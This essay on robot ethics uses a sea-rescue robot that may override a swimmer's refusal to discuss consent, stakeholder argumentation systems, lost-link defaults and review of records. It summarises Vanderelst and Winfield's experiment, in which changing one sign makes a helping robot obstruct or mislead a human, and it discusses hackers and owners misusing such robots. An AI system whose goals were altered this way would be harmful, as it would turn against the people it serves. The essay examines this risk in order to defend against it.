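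Persistent argument needn't be manipulative. Pullman and Hodgkinson's *The Curious Case of the De-ICD* describes a competent patient who wanted doctors to remove his implanted defibrillator. It had saved his life at least twice, and the doctors warned him that without it he would almost certainly have a potentially lethal cardiac event within two years. The consultation lasted more than eight months, and he did not change his mind. The robot has only minutes, so it should use them to tell the swimmer facts she lacks and stop once she shows that she understands them.

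### Who should decide?

The philosopher Jason Millar thinks engineers often skip the question of who should decide. In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), he imagines a driverless car approaching a narrow tunnel when a child trips and falls in the road. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar compares the choice to an end-of-life decision, which doctors generally leave to the patient. An engineer who programs one answer into every car makes that decision for every passenger, which Millar calls paternalism by design. *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making in Robots* likewise argues that designers need users' input in hard moral cases to respect autonomy and informed consent.

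The swimmer's case suits the argument better than the tunnel case, because only her own life is at stake, while the tunnel passenger has no authority over the child's life. But she neither owns nor operates the robot, so a designer who offers "the user" a choice of settings would be asking the lifeguard service. Millar also accepts that designers can't ask about everything. As in medicine, he would reserve explicit consent for choices serious enough to warrant it, and being dragged out of the sea surely qualifies.

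The swimmer could record her wishes before she goes in, while she is warm and has time to think, perhaps on a wristband that the robot can read. She could say whether the robot may pull her out if she is confused or unconscious. She can't foresee the particular storm, though, and she may change her mind, so a spoken "yes" at sea should override a registered "no". If she registered "pull me out whatever I say" and now refuses while clearly competent, her present refusal should probably take priority, because she still has authority over her own body. The registration matters more when her competence is in doubt, since it gives the robot a reason to think she would want it to use force.

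Most swimmers will never register anything, so somebody has to choose a default. A remote operator can talk to the person in the water, but she sees them through a wet camera, with a delay, and perhaps at the end of a long shift. If three people refuse at about the same time and each conversation takes five minutes, the third waits ten. *Knowledge Isn't Power* calls a human in the loop an oversimplified answer to over-reliance on machines, partly because people tend to conform to an opinion they have already heard. An operator who sees "confused, recommend force" before she hears the swimmer may simply agree. The service could ask for her judgement before showing her the robot's.

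A panel that includes swimmers, lifeguards, doctors and disabled people could spend months choosing the default. It would know nothing about the individual swimmer, but it would have a better claim than the manufacturer to decide how bad it is to override a refusal. The manufacturer knows the most about what the robot can sense and how strongly it grips, but if deaths lead to lawsuits and forced rescues lead only to complaints, it will be tempted to set A too low.

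| Who decides | Time needed | Information | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer, in advance | Minutes, before the swim | Her values and habits, but not today's danger | Strongest for her own body, if the record is hers and still current |
| Remote operator | Seconds to minutes, if she is free | This swimmer's answers, through a poor link | Good for applying a public policy, weak for inventing one |
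| Panel | Months | Evidence about swimmers in general | Good for defaults, if its members and reasons are public |
| Manufacturer | Months, during design | Sensors, failures and strength of the machine | Weak on moral questions, because its own liability is at stake |

The panel and the operator can share the decision, because a panel can decide that confusion justifies force, but only someone who hears the swimmer can judge whether she is confused. A swimmer who has registered her wishes can depart from the panel's default, as long as her choice affects only her.

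### Letting the stakeholders' rules argue

*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) proposes building a "moral council" into the machine, with a stand-in for each stakeholder. In its example, a smart home detects a teenager's marijuana. The parents' rules support telling only the parents, the manufacturer's rules oppose telling the police, and the law's rules require telling them. The program decides using a ranking of values that puts legality first. With one method of comparing sets of values, it calls the police, but with another, calling and not calling rank equally.

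Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, developed a fuller version based on *formal argumentation*. The program treats rules and facts as arguments that can defeat one another. It accepts an argument only if it rejects everything that defeats it, and a set of arguments that it can accept together is called an *extension*. If two extensions require incompatible actions, there is a moral dilemma. The advisor looks for a way out at four levels:

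1. It checks each stakeholder's arguments separately to see whether their conclusions clash.
2. It puts all the arguments together, so that one stakeholder's argument can defeat another's.
3. It combines the rules themselves, which can produce arguments that no stakeholder could make alone.
4. It applies rules about which stakeholder takes priority in the circumstances.

Suppose a muddled swimmer refuses rescue. Her rule forbids the robot to pull her out if she refuses. The lifeguard service's rule requires it to pull out anyone in danger, and the service counts two failed tests as confusion. The law permits the robot to pull out a confused swimmer. At the first two levels, her rule and the service's rule conflict and neither overrides the other. At the third, the service's definition of confusion combines with the law's permission. In this system a permission overrides an obligation that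 conflicts with it, so the swimmer's rule no longer applies and the robot pulls her out.

If she passes the tests, that argument is no longer available. Unless the law includes a permission to leave competent people in the water, the case goes to the fourth level, where a priority rule decides it. Liao and colleagues assume that the priority rules already exist. Their system prevents a stakeholder from gaining priority based only on its own opinion, but somebody still has to decide whether the swimmer outranks the service, which was the original question about the informed swimmer.

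Combining rules can also increase the number of conflicting answers. In Liao and colleagues' main example, a smart speaker overhears evidence of a threat to many lives. The second level leaves two incompatible answers and the third leaves three. Only the priority rules resolve the conflict, and the speaker reports the threat rather than protecting its user's privacy.

The advisor has an advantage over a hidden set of weights because it can explain a decision by listing the arguments that won and what defeated the others. After a forced rescue, the swimmer could find out that the service's test for confusion was decisive and challenge that test. Liao and colleagues don't have the stakeholders settle everything before deployment because the stakeholders can change over a machine's lifetime, and because keeping their rules separate shows who supported what. But the stakeholders must still foresee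 the sensitive situations, and the examples are worked out on paper, not tested at sea.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) explains that the stand-ins exist because stakeholders can't send in their views while a machine is deciding in real time. That is true of legislators and manufacturers, but the swimmer is present. While she can speak, the robot should use her own answers instead of a stand-in's guesses, though a stand-in might represent her once she is unconscious.

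The robot may also run out of time, because each level can add exponentially more extensions to check. For urgent decisions, Liao and colleagues suggest starting at the first level and improving the recommendation until a deadline. If dilemmas remain even at the fourth level, they mention the option of letting the machine choose freely among all its actions. A rescue robot that reaches its deadline without an answer should instead stand by, unless she has started to drown.

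### When the link fails

Many drones fly home when they lose radio contact. This would be a bad default for a rescue robot, because leaving would raise the swimmer's risk from 8% to 30% when nobody could contact her through the robot. Stopping the motors would be little better, because the robot would drift away.

If the robot loses its link to the operator, it should keep standing by, try to reconnect and tell the swimmer that no operator is listening. It should follow the last human judgement about her as long as her condition stays the same. If she had passed the tests and still answers clearly, the lost link is no new reason to seize her. If she goes silent or starts to sink, the robot should pull her out, unless she had competently refused rescue even in that situation.

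The difficult case is a swimmer who seems confused while the robot is out of contact with its operator. Waiting for a human would better protect her autonomy but might be fatal, and under English law the robot's authority to act without one is doubtful. The panel should therefore decide in advance what evidence the robot needs before it acts, such as two failed tests in water calm enough to hear her, together with a visible decline in her swimming. When contact returns, the operator needs a short account of what has changed before taking control. Otherwise, the operator may spend the first minute working out whom the robot is holding and why.

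### Responsibility and records

The people who build, buy, deploy and supervise the robot are each responsible for what they control, because they can owe damages and answer questions at an inquest and the robot can't. The manufacturer is responsible for a grip that breaks wrists, the service for sending one robot when two were needed, and the operator for ignoring a clear answer. It would be unfair to blame an operator for a policy she didn't write when she had ten seconds to cancel a forced rescue. Before deploying the robot, a service should also practise dealing with lost links, flat batteries and struggling swimmers, using volunteers who can stop the exercise.

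Whenever the robot overrides a refusal, it should record the swimmer's words, the questions it asked, its estimates of her risk and competence, the other actions it tried and the name of anyone who approved the force. A reviewer who doesn't work for the service or the manufacturer could then check whether a milder action would have worked. The swimmer should be able to see the record and dispute it. Because the record may show a frightened person in a swimsuit, the service should limit who else can watch it and should delete it after a fixed period.

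The reviewer should examine deaths and a random sample of the refusals that the robot respected, as well as the overrides. If the review covered only overrides, a robot that wrongly left confused people in the water would look excellent because it would have few of them.

Records can also show that the robot overestimates danger, but this takes many cases. If the robot estimates an 8% risk of death for each of 50 swimmers and stands by, about four should die. If only one or none does, the estimates may be too high, but there would be about an 8% chance of so few deaths even if they were correct. With 500 swimmers, ten deaths instead of the expected 40 would leave little doubt that the estimates were too high. Few services will ever collect that many cases alone, so they have good reason to share their records.

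### Turning the same machine to other ends

A robot that can seize people for their own good can also seize them for other reasons. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), Vanderelst and Winfield provide the strongest experimental support for this worry. They altered a robot built to help people, using two 60-centimetre-tall Nao robots. One stood in for a human and walked towards one of two buttons on the floor, with no information about which was correct. The other had that information, and about once a second it predicted what would happen if it did nothing, walked to either button or pointed at either.

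It scored each predicted outcome for itself and for the human by

$$s_j=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(d_j-0.25)}},$$

where d is the final distance in metres from the wrong button. The score is about 0.08 for someone standing on the wrong button and almost 1 for someone a metre away. A single line of code then determined what the robot pursued:

| Version | Score it maximised | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's | Waved and pointed when the human headed for the wrong button |
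| Competitive | Its own | Went to the correct button itself, even if it blocked the human |
| Aggressive | Minus the human's | Pointed to the wrong button when the human headed for the right one |

Vanderelst and Winfield say this result is hardly surprising. A robot that can predict what would help someone can also predict what would harm her. Changing a plus or minus sign in the code of a sea rescue robot could make it stop swimmers from reaching the beach instead of saving them from drowning.

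In 2016, Vanderelst and Winfield still advocated ethical robots, provided that legislation supported them. In the version published in 2018, they conclude that the risk of tampering raises serious doubts about building ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all. They worry about dishonest manufacturers, users or engineers who choose dangerous settings and, above all, hackers who alter a whole fleet. They argue that explicit ethical rules make a robot uniquely vulnerable because an attacker has only a few rules to change.

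The experiments don't establish that last claim, since they didn't compare the altered robot with one that had no ethical rules. A remote-controlled boat with a strong arm would be dangerous if a hacker controlled it, even if it had never estimated anyone's competence. Removing the ethical rules would leave the arm in place and remove the program's safeguard against using it on a competent swimmer.

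However, Vanderelst and Winfield's advice conflicts with Millar's, because Millar wants people to choose how a machine treats them, while Vanderelst and Winfield would rather have no adjustable ethics settings. A registry of swimmers' wishes is a set of such settings. Somebody could enter "do not rescue me" under another person's name so that the robot would not rescue that person. The registry should therefore verify who is making an entry, let people change only their own and notify them of any change. Each swimmer could then choose between standby and force for herself without being able to change what happens to anyone else.

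Vanderelst and Winfield also discuss making a robot check its rules against a secure server and operate without them if the check fails. That may suit a robot whose ordinary behaviour is harmless. A rescue robot whose rules fail the check should lose the ability to grip anyone who resists, but keep its float, its loudspeaker and its ability to lift someone who has gone limp. Under this compromise, confused swimmers who struggle would have no rescuer until a lifeguard arrives, and an attacker could trigger the failure on purpose.

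Protecting the robots from hackers does not stop their owners from misusing them. A council might use them to remove people who swim after hours, and a border force might use them to turn back people trying to land. The law that permits forced rescue should limit it to immediate danger to the swimmer's life, and the reviewer should be able to withdraw a service's permission to use force if the reviewer finds from its records that it has started using rescues to enforce other rules.
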